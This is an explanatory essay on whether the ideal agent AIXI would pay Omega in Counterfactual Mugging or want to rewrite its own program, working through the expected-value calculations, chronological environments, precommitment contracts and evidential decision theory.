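# Would AIXI need to rewrite itself to pay in Counterfactual Mugging?

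## The bet, the agent and the question

Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. It describes a bet in which an agent is asked to hand over $100 and gets nothing back, although agents who would pay do better on average than agents who would refuse. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. It is uncomputable, meaning no computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for how an agent with unlimited computing power would learn and plan. The usual view is that AIXI would keep the $100. A bolder claim is that AIXI would see what this costs it and want to rewrite its own program so that it pays.

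### The bet

The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and the theory of AI. A being called Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Omega is completely honest and can work out what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

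Nesov does the sum from the point of view of someone who does not yet know how the coin will land. The expected gain is:

- for an agent that would pay on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- for an agent that would refuse on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once the coin has landed tails, paying brings −$100, refusing brings $0, and nothing the agent does can bring back the $10,000. Neither this calculation nor the earlier one contains a mistake. They differ in whether the heads case still counts after the agent has learned that it did not happen. Updating means dropping the possibilities that contradict an observation and reweighting the rest, so an agent that updates on tails leaves the heads case out of the sum. On heads, the agent has nothing to decide, because Omega pays or does not pay according to its prediction of what the agent would do on tails.

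Nesov adds several conditions that each rule out an easy reason for paying. The deal is unique and Omega will never return, so the agent cannot benefit later from a reputation for paying. The agent's choice changes nothing else in the world. In a postscript, Nesov addresses readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which other outcomes occur in other branches of reality. He asks them to assume that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost all branches, so that no other copy of the agent receives the $10,000.

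The most important detail for the question about AIXI is that the agent hears of the game only after the toss. Nesov describes what it could do with advance notice: sign a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for $100. On tails it would then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it would pay even if it cared only about the money in front of it. Nesov mentions the contract to exclude it. The agent can't sign a contract about a game it hasn't heard of, so it has only its own "ritual of cognition" to rely on.

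One commenter under Nesov's post offered an everyday version of the case. Two lottery tickets remain, one of them worth $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you at $100, picks the loser, and asks for his money back. The commenter asked whether you would give it to him. One reader replied that you do owe Bob the $100, and another agreed, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But other readers pointed out differences from Omega's bet. You have a long relationship with Bob, so the $100 is partly an investment in it, and you may want him to do you such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings from a friend who would not have repaid him. Without the friendship, the future favours and the purchase on your behalf, and with a prediction added, the intuition that one should pay becomes much weaker.

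Nesov may not have been the first to think of the bet. Another commenter pointed to a 2007 report in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a similar problem by a colleague named Korff. The later discussion of AIXI used the LessWrong version, with its name and dollar amounts.

### The agent

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step, AIXI outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to maximize its total reward over its lifetime.

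AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it starts with every computer program that reads the actions so far and prints the next percept as a hypothesis. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. This weighting makes AIXI strongly favor simple explanations, without ruling out in advance any explanation that a program can express.

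The programs are all chronological environments, which matters a good deal for a bet like Nesov's. In such an environment, the next percept depends only on the actions and percepts so far, never on what the agent would have done in another history.

*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post that proposes a change to Hutter's design, first sets out the rule for an AIXI with a finite lifetime. With a for actions and e for percepts, and with the letter in brackets after each "max" or "Σ" showing what it ranges over, the rule is:

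chosen action = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(eₖ…eₘ | h, aₖ…aₘ) }

Here k is the current step, m is the last step of the agent's life, and h is the history of every action and percept before step k. Each r is the reward in the percept with the same index. "Max" gives the value of the best action, Σ sums over every possible percept, and the "arg max" at the front gives the best action itself.

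The remaining symbol, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the probability of the future percepts eₖ…eₘ, given the history h and the actions. It equals the total weight of the programs that would have printed exactly the percepts in h and then go on to print eₖ…eₘ, divided by the total weight of all the programs that would have printed exactly the percepts in h. The divisor is the same whatever the agent does next, so leaving it out would not change the agent's choice.

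*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) stresses the same point about agents of this type, that expected utility at every step after the first is conditional on the environment's earlier output. So updating is part of AIXI's definition. A program that would have printed something else at any earlier step no longer contributes to the expected utility.

A small example illustrates the formula with two programs instead of infinitely many. An agent faces a machine with two levers and has two pulls, so m = 2. The left lever gives a reward of 2 under either program. The right lever always gives 0 under program A and 5 under program B. A is 2 bits long and B is 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Dividing by the total, 3/8, gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3.

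If the agent pulls left first, it gets 2 and learns nothing, because both programs print the same percept. For the second pull, the left lever is still worth 2, while the right lever is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 5, or about 1.67. The agent therefore pulls left again and ends with 4.

Now suppose it pulls right first. With probability 2/3 it sees a reward of 0, which rules out B, and it does best to switch to the left lever for a total of 2. With probability 1/3 it sees a reward of 5, which rules out A, and it stays with the right lever for a total of 10. The average is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10, or about 4.67.

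The agent therefore pulls right, although pulling left would be better if it had only one pull. Any fixed pair of pulls does worse (the best is left twice, for 4), because the second action can't depend on the first percept. The formula allows this dependence by placing the later "max" inside the sum over earlier percepts.

At the second pull, the agent applies the formula again with k = 2 and the longer history, rather than looking up a stored plan. If the first pull gave 0, program B contradicts the history, so the sum no longer includes the 5 that B would have given.

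### Disposition, precommitment and self-modification

People discussing the bet tend to conflate being disposed to pay, binding oneself to pay, and rewriting one's own program. Each can lead an agent to give Omega the $100, but each requires something different of the agent.

An agent has a disposition to pay if it would pay when the coin came up tails. This disposition is part of the agent's policy, the complete rule that fixes an action for every possible history. Omega predicts and rewards the disposition, however the agent came to have it. An agent might have it from the start, because its ordinary way of deciding gives the answer "pay". A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* argued that everyone should want such a disposition. If Omega told you that you would have received $10,000, except that it simulated you on tails and you refused, you would wish you were the sort of person who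 pays. To be that sort of person, you have to pay when tails comes up. A sceptic answered that the even chance of $10,000 has already passed by then, and that giving up the money does not bring it back. Both had the arithmetic right, but they disagreed about the moment from which to judge a disposition.

Precommitment is a step taken in advance that fixes or constrains a later choice. The $1,000 contract is an example. It changes the agent's payoffs but not how the agent decides. Someone who signs it may still think that paying for a counterfactual benefit is foolish, but will pay to avoid the penalty.

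Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes the program that will choose its later actions. The resulting agent is its successor, which may evaluate its options differently. A rewrite is one way to acquire a disposition to pay, and it can also serve as a precommitment if the agent makes it early enough. But a rewrite requires much more than a contract does, because the agent must have an available action that changes its own code. Nothing in AIXI's formula identifies such an action. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which studied agents closely patterned on AIXI that could change their own code, had to assume that the agent's code is part of the environment and that the environment can read and write it.

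Confusing these ideas has already led to one bad argument about AIXI. A LessWrong commenter suspected that AIXI cannot precommit to paying because it computes its action afresh at every step. Others replied that this does not follow, since an agent whose computation outputs "pay" each time has no need to precommit, and a good decision procedure would pay without doing so. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open what AIXI would actually compute, and one of those replying admitted to being unsure whether AIXI has a "nature" of the required sort at all.

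### Where the claim comes from

That exchange took place under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, a LessWrong post, online by June 2012, whose main concern is human selfishness. Dai asks how one might build a selfish agent and lists three designs:

- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. AIXI is his example, since its reward arrives as part of its percepts.
- The agent has a fixed utility function over the state of the world, with a detailed description of the agent itself written in when someone creates it. Dai connects this with updateless decision theory, on which an agent picks the policy that looks best before any observation and then keeps to it.
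- The agent's utility function is about the world but changes as it learns. It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Dai says that neither AIXI-like agents nor agents with changing utility are reflectively consistent, because both refuse to pay the Counterfactual Mugger. An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its own standards, it does not want to replace its way of deciding. Dai's claim sounds like a prediction because he adds that an AI would use its decision theory to judge that same theory, and would modify itself if it found the theory inadequate.

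Dai moves quickly, though, from saying that an agent would refuse the bet to saying that it would want to change itself. He explains this only for the agent with changing utility, which would best serve its current values by turning itself into an agent with a static copy of them. He gives no such derivation for AIXI. But he suggests that humans may once have been agents of either kind and have since modified themselves, so he evidently thinks that either kind could do so.

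A commenter asked whether the mugging was the only objection to perception-based utility, given that the mugging does not seem to have a right answer. The reply gave a case without Omega. You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist would want that copy to choose the 2 units. Afterwards the copy, also an egoist, takes the 1 unit for itself. So the egoist has a reason to become a different kind of agent before the copying starts. This argument is cleaner than the one from the mugging, but that is partly because the egoist, unlike Nesov's agent, knows what is coming.

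The claim about AIXI appears further down the same page. One participant had asked why AIXI would refuse to pay, and another had answered with a much simplified AIXI that has only two environments, one for each side of the coin. A commenter then said that the outcome depends on how one writes the utility function, because an AIXI that maximises revenue across all its copies in the multiverse would pay, while one that maximises revenue in its own timeline would not. The commenter thought the refusal was a problem for AIXI, which "would want to self-modify", but added the caveat "if I have analysed it correctly", and no calculation followed. Someone objected in the next reply that AIXI has no concept of copies of itself and cannot even find itself in the universe it is modelling.

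The claim began as an aside in a comment thread, and it raises three questions. Does AIXI refuse to pay? If it does, would it calculate that it could gain by becoming an agent that pays? And could it represent such a change and carry it out? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. An agent may refuse the bet and see nothing wrong with refusing, and an agent that would gain from a rewrite might be unable to describe one to itself.

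## Why AIXI refuses once it has seen tails

The usual argument that AIXI refuses takes only a few lines. In the thread under *Where do selfish values come from?*, a participant replaced AIXI's infinitely many programs with two environments. Omega's coin lands heads in one and tails in the other, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. Assume that AIXI's reward is simply the money it gains or loses. The heads environment never produces the percept "tails" and the tails environment always does, so after seeing tails AIXI gets:

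- probability of the tails environment: (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1
- value of paying: 1 × (−$100) = −$100
- value of refusing: 1 × $0 = $0

AIXI keeps its money. The $10,000 prize and Omega's prediction only affect what happens on heads, which now has a probability of zero. A prize a million times larger would therefore make no difference, and neither would a more accurate Omega. For the same reason, AIXI's choice doesn't depend on whether Omega could follow the reasoning of an uncomputable agent, which one commenter doubted.

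According to an earlier LessWrong comment, AIXI would not give Omega the money "since it updates". Once AIXI has updated on seeing tails, the $10,000 it could have received on heads no longer counts in its decision.

But updating is only part of the reason. Suppose someone built an AIXI that skipped this step and kept a weight of 0.5 on each environment. The heads environment gives some reward X, which is either $10,000 or nothing. The values are now:

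- paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × X
- refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × X

Paying is still worse by $50. X is the same in both lines because AIXI's environments are chronological, so what happens after heads cannot depend on what the agent would do on tails. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020), a paper on another puzzle about a predictor, makes the general point that AIXI's environment cannot depend on AIXI's policy. In Nesov's bet, X does depend on the agent's policy. An agent will pay only if it keeps the heads case in the sum and also treats the prize as depending on its own choice on tails, and AIXI does neither.

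### How AIXI would learn about the bet

Nesov had once thought that AIXI refuses, but in the thread under Dai's post he was no longer sure, because he doubted what it means for AIXI to face this bet. With most agents, a decision theorist assumes that the agent understands the problem, and in effect writes the terms of the bet into its picture of the world. The agent has to be given these terms separately from seeing the coin, because seeing a coin land tails doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to hand over $100.

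AIXI has no obvious place for a description of the bet, since anything Omega tells it is one more string of observations. Many programs output the same speech from Omega followed by the same tails. In some, Omega is honest and never returns, while in others it lies, or comes back a week later to reward anyone who paid. AIXI's choice depends on how much weight it gives each of these programs. Nesov asked how the weights would have to be distributed for us to say that someone had properly explained the bet to AIXI. He thought the programs that output tails and model the bet correctly might imply paying.

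A short calculation shows when this matters. Let e be AIXI's credence, after seeing tails, in programs where paying brings a later reward R that refusing would not bring. In all the other programs, paying brings nothing. Then:

- value of paying: −$100 + e × R
- value of refusing: $0

So AIXI pays when e × R is more than $100. This requires a credence above 10% if R is $1,000, above 1% if R is $10,000 and above 0.01% if R is $1 million.

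Suppose that only two programs are consistent with seeing tails. One gives no further reward, and the other is n bits longer and gives $10,000 to an agent that has paid. Under AIXI's weighting, e = 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and e must reach 1% for AIXI to pay. With six extra bits, e is 1/65 and the later reward is worth about $154, so AIXI pays. With seven, e is 1/129 and the reward is worth about $78, so AIXI refuses. Seven bits is less than a single character usually takes up in a text file, and a rule for rewarding payers would probably need a good deal more. The real AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, though, and their lengths depend on the programming language its designer chose, so nobody can say what the true value of e is.

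Programs that reward refusal give AIXI a reason to refuse. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. The nearest equivalent for AIXI is a program in which refusing brings a later reward. If AIXI has credence d in such programs and the reward is again R, it pays only when (e − d) × R is more than $100. Others in that discussion dismissed No-mega because the problem stipulates Omega and doesn't mention No-mega. That is a fair answer for a human reader, but we can't stipulate AIXI's credences, because only its prior and its history determine e and d.

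Another commenter suggested imagining a world where Omega is well known and has a long record of keeping its promises. That record could help somewhat, because it would eliminate many of the programs in which Omega lies. But if the record consists of Omega's past dealings with AIXI, it is also evidence that Omega tends to come back, and Nesov's bet requires that Omega never does.

The choice of prior alone can determine whether AIXI pays. *AIXIjs* (2017) reproduces a theorem that Jan Leike and Hutter published in 2015. For any computable policy and any small positive number ε, there is a universal prior under which following the policy is AIXI's only best action, provided that AIXI has followed it so far and that its expected reward from continuing is above ε. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an agent with this "dogmatic prior" starts with a strong belief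 that if it ever departs from the policy, it will receive zero reward forever. The agent may never find out that this belief is false, since it never departs from the policy. "Pay whenever Omega asks" and "Never pay Omega" are both computable policies, so there are versions of AIXI that pay and versions that refuse.

None of these cases counts as paying for the reason that Nesov's bet tests, because he stipulated that nothing else in reality changes as a result of the choice. An AIXI that pays because e × R is more than $100 doubts that stipulation and is buying a chance of a real reward. The same motive appears when the bet is repeated. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argued that one should then pay, because doing so improves the chance of getting the $10,000 in the next round. The entry adds that causal decision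 theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, seems to recommend the same. If paying now would make Omega pay out on heads in one further round, R is 0.5 × $10,000, or $5,000, and AIXI pays if its credence e is above 2%.

Changing the prize on heads would show which of the two motives an agent has. If the prize is cut to $50, agents that would pay lose $25 on average. An agent that had been paying for the sake of the heads case would now refuse, but an AIXI that expects a later reward would keep paying, since it never considered the prize on heads.

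An AIXI that believed the terms of the bet would refuse to pay after seeing tails. For such an AIXI, every surviving program takes $100 from an agent that pays, takes nothing from one that refuses, and is otherwise the same in both cases. Paying therefore comes out $100 worse than refusing, however AIXI divides its weight among the programs. This holds even if a program simulates the heads world in great detail. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) puts it, AIXI tries to maximize its total future reward, so a program can count in favor of paying only if it gives more reward afterwards to an agent that pays. Nesov is right that "tails" alone doesn't determine what AIXI does, and it remains unclear how anyone could get AIXI to believe the terms.

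### Counting copies in other branches

Another participant thought AIXI refuses because of its utility function rather than its uncertainty. On this view, AIXI would pay if it maximised revenue across all its copies in the multiverse.

Whether an agent that cares about all its copies should pay depends on f, the share of branches in which the coin lands heads. If every copy would pay, the average revenue per branch is f × $10,000 − (1 − f) × $100, which is positive when f is above about 1%. With an even split it is $4,950, the figure Nesov calculated for the time before the toss. But Nesov's postscript rules out an even split. On tails f is close to zero, so even an agent that cares about all its copies should refuse. Someone in the thread made a similar point with a coin that stands for a distant digit of pi, which is the same in every universe.

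So the proposal recommends paying only in a version of the bet that Nesov had excluded, where some copies actually receive $10,000 because others gave up $100. Paying is then a good deal for the copies as a group, whatever one thinks about benefits that exist only in a counterfactual.

The proposal also changes what AIXI is, because AIXI adds up only the rewards in its own percepts, and money that a copy receives in another branch never appears there. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* makes the broader complaint that AIXI can optimize only the input it receives, not parts of the world it can't observe. That complaint applies here because AIXI can't observe the other branch.

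A designer could replace the sum of rewards with another utility function. The same post describes a variant by the LessWrong author Anja, in which utility depends on the whole sequence of actions and observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a general class of utility functions for AIXI, which includes earlier proposals such as an agent that seeks surprise instead of reward. A designer could therefore make AIXI pay the $100 by assigning high utility to paying, but the agent would then value paying itself, whatever Omega offered on heads. The earnings of the agent's copies are harder to include, because a record of one agent's actions and observations doesn't contain them.

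The objection that AIXI cannot understand the concept of copies of itself relies on AIXI being uncomputable while all its hypotheses are computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same limit, stating that AIXI cannot consider itself or other AIXI agents as part of its environment. Nesov replied that AIXI is a formal definition of a strategy, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a definition understands something. His critic later admitted to having oversimplified, and agreed that AIXI's behavior depends on exactly how the problem and AIXI are specified.

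That exchange doesn't make the proposal work, because an agent that maximises revenue "across all its copies" needs a test for which parts of a simulated world are copies of it, and AIXI's definition contains no such test. The person who made the proposal seems to have partly accepted this, since they later suggested "hacking" AIXI by giving it a multiverse-aware environment and utility function. That may be possible, but it would produce a different agent, so it wouldn't show what AIXI does.

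### Recomputing at every step

AIXI's formula fixes an action for every history, except when equally good actions tie, and there is no tie between −$100 and $0. Applying the formula again to the same history gives the same action, so AIXI has a stable disposition, which in the two-environment case is to refuse. The argument that AIXI can't precommit because it recomputes its action at every step therefore reaches the right conclusion for a bad reason.

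An agent can also recompute everything and still pay. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes one such agent, which has a list of programs that represent possible worlds. Whenever it receives an input, it estimates how all the programs would run under each output it could give, then chooses the output with the highest expected utility. It keeps no promise from an earlier step and does no explicit Bayesian updating.

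Dai's first illustration is Counterfactual Mugging. When the agent hears that the coin landed tails, it keeps the heads program in its sum, and Omega's payment in that program depends on the output the agent is considering. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. This agent starts from scratch at the same moment as AIXI but pays where AIXI refuses, because its sum includes the heads case, which AIXI has dropped, and the payment's dependence on the agent's output, which AIXI's environments cannot express.

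A commenter on Dai's post on selfishness wondered whether a designer could build the right disposition into AIXI's initial utility function, but doubted that anyone could foresee all the scenarios where AIXI would need it.

Recomputing also doesn't make AIXI depart from its earlier plans. Its formula already takes its later choices into account. Once a percept arrives, the surviving programs keep their relative weights, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, so AIXI makes the choice it had expected to make. If AIXI considered Omega's bet before the toss and believed the terms, it would expect to refuse on tails, and it would then refuse.

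## Whether AIXI would see a gain in committing before the toss

People often claim that an agent that refuses to pay Omega on tails would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. Such an agent would want one thing before the toss and another afterwards, so it would have a motive to commit itself to paying in advance. Whether this is true of AIXI depends on what AIXI thinks can affect the $10,000 prize.

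### What the prize can depend on

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives a formal condition for a chronological environment. Write ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁a₂…) for the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e₁…eₜ when the agent's actions are a₁a₂… . The environment is chronological if

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁a₂…) = ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁a′₂…) whenever the two action sequences agree up to step t.

If two agents differ only in whether they would pay on tails, then on heads they take exactly the same actions up to the moment of the prize. Every chronological environment therefore gives them the prize with the same probability.

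AIXI can't overcome this restriction by learning. In Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the agent's mixture consists of all chronological environments that are enumerable, meaning that a program can approximate their probabilities from below. No amount of evidence can make AIXI assign positive probability to an environment outside that mixture.

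Lê Nguyên Hoang explains that a theorem in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* does not apply to AIXI because the environment is independent of AIXI's policy. In the proof, an agent must choose one of n boxes. Omega works out how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each box, and puts the reward in the first box whose probability is 1/n or less. The agent must then assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to choosing an empty box, which is 90% with ten boxes. No environment in AIXI's mixture can do this to AIXI. Hoang considers this a drawback, since others can study an agent that is part of the world and act on what they find.

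*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines the kind of environment that AIXI leaves out. An "extended environment" takes the agent itself as an input along with the history, so it can simulate the agent in situations that never arise. In one example, the environment starts by simulating the agent after a history that contains the action b. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent would then do a, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always does a scores 1, while an agent that does a everywhere except after that history scores 0. The two behave identically, because neither ever does b and so neither reaches that history. Omega does much the same on heads, except that the coin, rather than the agent's actions, rules out the simulated history.

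This makes Counterfactual Mugging harder for AIXI than Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. AIXI would see what the opaque box contained only after choosing, so a chronological program can make the contents depend on the choice, even if the physics it describes is strange. In Counterfactual Mugging, the choice occurs on tails and the prize on heads, so no chronological program can make the prize depend on the choice.

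### No way to commit

The calculations for the next three versions of the bet apply AIXI's formula and do not come from a published paper. In all three versions, AIXI knows before the toss that the coin is fair and that Omega will ask for $100 if it lands tails.

Suppose first that AIXI can do nothing to bind itself. It may be unsure what Omega has predicted, so let q be its credence that Omega will pay on heads. Because all its environments are chronological, q is the same whatever AIXI plans to do on tails:

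- plan to pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000 = −$50 + $5,000q
- plan to refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × q × $10,000 = $5,000q

Refusing is better by $50 for every value of q. If AIXI is 99% sure of the prize, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $4,950. If it expects no prize, paying is worth −$50 and refusing is worth $0. Nesov compares $4,950 with $0 by setting q to 1 for the agent that pays and to 0 for the agent that refuses, but AIXI has to use the same q for both choices.

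Before the toss, AIXI already prefers to refuse to pay, so it has no reason to constrain its later self. It still does badly, because a reliable Omega foresees the refusal and pays nothing on heads. But if AIXI had expected the prize and then saw heads without it, it would conclude only that this Omega doesn't pay. It couldn't conclude that Omega would have paid a different kind of agent.

### A contract before the toss

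Now give AIXI the contract that Nesov described, under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega on tails. Signing costs c. Omega can see the contract, and AIXI believes that Omega will pay on heads if AIXI has signed and won't pay otherwise. The values are:

- sign: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 − c = $4,950 − c
- don't sign: $0

AIXI treats signing as an ordinary purchase and signs for any price below $4,950. It signs before the toss, so its signature is already in the history if the coin lands heads, and a chronological environment can make the prize depend on it.

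The contract works only because the penalty is greater than $100. With a penalty of $50, AIXI would refuse Omega and pay the penalty. Omega would foresee this, and the contract would be worth −$25 − c.

AIXI doesn't have to be certain how Omega will respond. Let q₁ be its credence in the prize if it signs and q₀ its credence if it doesn't. It signs when

$5,000 × (q₁ − q₀) > $50 + c.

A free contract therefore has to raise the chance of the prize by more than 1 percentage point, and a contract that costs $1,000 has to raise it by more than 21 points. If AIXI thinks Omega has already made its decision, q₁ equals q₀ and AIXI won't sign even for free. The same reasoning applies if AIXI binds itself with a deposit or a change to its own code instead of a contract, provided that AIXI can take that action and Omega responds to it.

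A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* made the choice harder by adding No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. When the agent opens a magic box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise, Omega comes out and offers the usual bet. The agent can precommit before opening the box. If both beings respond to the precommitment, committing to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and committing to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better when p is below about 33%. (Another commenter got 9/29, or about 31%, by treating Omega's request as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) AIXI could make this comparison too, because each being would be responding to something AIXI had already done.

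### Playing many times

In the third version there is no contract, but Omega repeats the game. On heads, Omega pays if AIXI handed over the $100 the last time the coin landed tails. AIXI can represent this rule because the prize now depends on an earlier action instead of a hypothetical one.

Each $100 payment earns $10,000 for every heads before the next tails. In a long series there is one such heads on average, so a payment earns an average of $10,000. With n rounds left after the payment, the average number of heads is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, so a payment earns an average of $7,500 with two rounds left, $5,000 with one and nothing in the last round. An AIXI that knew Omega's rule would pay on every tails except one in the last round.

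AIXI would have to learn the rule first. Suppose it has credence e that Omega rewards past payers, and otherwise believes that Omega never pays anyone. To find out, it must pay on tails and keep paying until the coin lands heads. On average this takes two payments, so if Omega never pays, the test costs $200. If Omega does reward payers, AIXI then earns about $4,950 per round. With 1,000 rounds to go, the test is worthwhile if e exceeds about 0.004%. If AIXI is choosing between only two programs, the one in which Omega rewards payers can be up to 14 bits longer than the other and the test is still worthwhile. The limit was only six bits when paying could earn just a single later reward of $10,000.

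If e is too low, AIXI refuses to pay and never learns which hypothesis is true. Both hypotheses predict that an agent that hasn't paid gets no prize on heads, so e stays the same while the number of remaining rounds falls. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. So AIXI can learn to pay in repeated play, but it isn't guaranteed to.

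It matters that this Omega looks at past payments, because an Omega that simulated the agent afresh in every round would pose a different problem. Alexander and colleagues studied a game close to that second version, which they call Tempting Button. The agent passes through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. If there is a button, pushing it earns 1 point and leaving it alone loses 1. If there is no button, the environment simulates the agent to see whether it would push one, and the agent loses 1 point if it would and gains 1 if it wouldn't. Always pushing averages −0.5 points per room, and never pushing averages +0.5.

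Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on this game for 100,000 steps, and all four did worse than they would have by never touching a button. PPO did best, averaging about −0.24, and the other three scored between −0.45 and −0.50.

It is less clear how AIXI itself would do in this game. It can't represent the true rule, but an ordinary program can imitate it with the rule that, in a room without a button, the agent gains 1 point if it left the last button alone and loses 1 if it didn't. An AIXI that believed this would leave a button alone, because it would expect to give up 2 points by doing so and to gain 2 in each of the three rooms that on average come before the next button. A simulated AIXI would reason in the same way, so the rewards would come as expected. AIXI would be doing the right thing because of a false belief about what causes its rewards. Near the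 end of its life, with too few rooms left to make up for the 2 points, it would push again, and the simulation would show this immediately.

Value-based learners, which are simpler than AIXI, estimate how good each action is and favor the best. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that these learners cannot converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if each of its actions still looks best once the environment has adjusted to the policy. Paying Omega on tails isn't ratifiable, because refusing is $100 better even when Omega expects payment. Leaving the button alone isn't ratifiable either. The theorem doesn't cover AIXI, which plans over whole hypotheses about its environment, but AIXI has the same problem whenever it understands the bet correctly.

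### What it means to be asked beforehand

The claim that an agent would have seen the value of agreeing is ambiguous, because there are different ways to ask.

Someone might ask AIXI before the toss which plan it prefers. It prefers to refuse, so on this reading the claim is false.

Omega might instead ask for a promise that AIXI is free to break. If AIXI thinks Omega pays for the promise alone, then promising and paying is worth $4,950, while promising and refusing is worth $5,000, so AIXI would promise and then refuse. In Nesov's bet, Omega is a reliable predictor and would predict the refusal, so the promise would earn nothing.

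Omega might instead ask for a binding answer. If AIXI says yes, Omega automatically takes the $100 on tails and pays on heads; otherwise it does neither. Saying yes is free and has an expected value of $4,950, against $0 for saying no, so AIXI says yes. This is the only case in which the common claim is true of AIXI, and it is true because the answer is an action with consequences, not because AIXI has come to approve of paying.

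The claim may hold more widely for a human who follows causal decision theory. They could reason that forming a firm intention now changes their brain, and that a predictor who examines their brain later will find the intention there, so making the decision can itself help cause the prize. In AIXI's formula, by contrast, planning is only part of the calculation, and only the resulting action affects the environment.

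### Agents that treat their actions as evidence

An agent that regards itself as part of its environment might see the bet differently. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies agents whose environment has a hidden state containing information about the agent, such as facts about its program. The hidden state influences both what the agent does and what it receives, so an action can be evidence about the hidden state without affecting it.

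Evidential decision theory, unlike causal decision theory, uses this evidence. It judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $11,000. A causal agent that starts out thinking the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty values these options at $500,000 and $501,000, so it takes both boxes.

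Everitt and colleagues find two natural versions of evidential decision theory for agents that act over many steps. Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) predicts the next percept from the history and the next action. Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) predicts it from the history and the agent's whole future policy. Causal decision theory has only one sequential version (SCDT), because later actions can't cause earlier percepts. Everitt and colleagues prove that imposing a whole policy on the environment therefore gives the same prediction of the next percept as imposing only the next action. All three theories require a policy to be time consistent, meaning that at every step it prescribes the action the agent will then consider best.

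The two evidential theories, SPEDT and SAEDT, disagree about a problem in which a parasite makes people want to pet cats. Before the agent knows whether it will meet a kitten, it can see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4. A SPEDT agent takes the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values staying away from the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't go. A SAEDT agent doesn't use that evidence until it meets a kitten. It values staying away at about −4.3, so it goes.

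Two of the paper's variants of Newcomb's problem resemble Omega's bet more closely. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that costs it a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. SCDT signs if it can do so before the prediction, because it expects $700,000 if it signs and $501,000 if it doesn't. The evidential agents don't sign, since they would take only the opaque box anyway.

In the other variant, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents avoid looking, because after seeing the million they would take both boxes to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. By SPEDT's measure, a policy of looking and then taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000, and no policy is worth more. But SPEDT can't adopt it, because the agent would change its mind after looking.

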